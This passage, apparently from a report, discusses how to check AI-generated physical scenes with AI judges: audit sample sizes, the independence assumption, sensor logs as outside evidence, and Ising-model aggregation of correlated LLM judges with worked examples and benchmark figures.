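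Independent checking requires people to audit scenes that the judge accepted, and the number they audit limits what a developer can claim. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a program must handle about 4,600 random inputs without a failure before one can be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. By the same reasoning, people would have to check about 460 accepted liquid scenes and find no defects to be 99% confident that at most 1% are defective.

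If the generator is wrong 1% of the time and the judge misses 1% of defects, multiplying the two rates gives one escape in 10,000, provided the errors are independent. Confirming that rate directly would take about 46,000 checked scenes. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) rejects multiplication as a substitute for direct measurement in software on which lives depend, arguing that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability. A developer who lacks the resources to measure the escape rate usually lacks the resources to measure independence too.

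**Evidence that the generator never used.** A developer could take a real robot run and give the generator only its first frame and its actions. If the robot's force sensor shows that the gripper touched the cup after two seconds, and the cup in the generated clip slides away after one second, the clip is wrong whatever the judge's verdict. The sensor log has not passed through either model. The tracking used in physical-law checks offers some of the same benefit, though it relies on learned models. Such evidence covers only scenes that somebody has recorded, and it loses much of its value if a model related to the generator interprets it. Similarly, Littlewood and colleagues note that aircraft instruments that work on different physical principles may break down independently, but the programs that process their readings can still contain related mistakes.

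### Combining judges that are not independent

A developer with several dependent judges can try to model the dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, presented such a method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. An Ising model comes from the physics of magnets, where each atom points up or down and influences its neighbours. Here each judge's verdict takes the place of an atom. The probability of a set of verdicts J, given the true label y, is:

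P(J | y) ∝ exp(J·h(y) + J·W(y)·J)

The vector h contains one number per judge, measuring how strongly that judge leans towards a verdict. The matrix W contains a coupling for each pair of judges. A positive coupling means that the two agree more often than their separate leanings imply. If the couplings are the same for both labels, or all zero, the best way to combine the judges is a weighted vote. If the couplings differ between labels, the pattern of agreement carries information that a weighted vote doesn't use.

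Suppose two related judges behave like this:

| Verdicts of the related judges | Sound scene | Defective scene |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 30% | 45% |
| Both reject | 10% | 45% |
| Split | 60% | 10% |

A third, unrelated judge passes 60% of sound scenes and 45% of defective ones. It rejects a scene that the two related judges both pass. The scene still passes by majority vote, and narrowly passes a weighted vote computed as if all three judges were independent. The related judges both pass 30% of sound scenes and 45% of defective ones, so the chance of these three verdicts is 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% for a sound scene and 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 25% for a defective one. If half of all scenes are defective, this one is about twice as likely to be defective as sound, because the related judges tend to give the same verdict on defective scenes, whether it is right or wrong.

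Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that the loss can be extreme. In their construction, every judge gives each verdict half the time regardless of the true label, so a method that assumes independence can do no better than always guessing the more common label. A method that uses the couplings approaches perfect accuracy as the number of judges grows. The proof shows that such cases exist but gives little evidence of how common they are.

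They also tested the method on three text tasks, with judges from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek:

| Task | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Same couplings for both labels | Separate couplings for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of search results | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxic content | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Quality of summaries | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

Most of the gain comes from allowing couplings at all. Letting them differ between labels adds about a point on two tasks but loses half a point on the third, perhaps because the larger model needs more data.

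The couplings also show that switching to another company's model can make little difference. On search relevance, the average coupling was 0.375 between models from different companies and 0.397 between Meta's models. The gap was wider on toxic content, at 0.296 against 0.488. Balasubramanian and colleagues say that models from the same company are consistently more strongly coupled, but on summaries the DeepSeek models were slightly less coupled with each other (0.098) than models from different companies (0.111).

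The method's main weakness for screening is that the judges' verdicts are its only evidence of the true labels. It alternates between estimating the labels from the verdicts and adjusting the couplings to fit those estimates. If every judge passes the clip in which water stays in a tipped glass, nothing in the model's data indicates a defect. People would have to label some of the clips that all the judges passed before the model could learn that unanimous approval of a liquid scene is less reliable than it appears.
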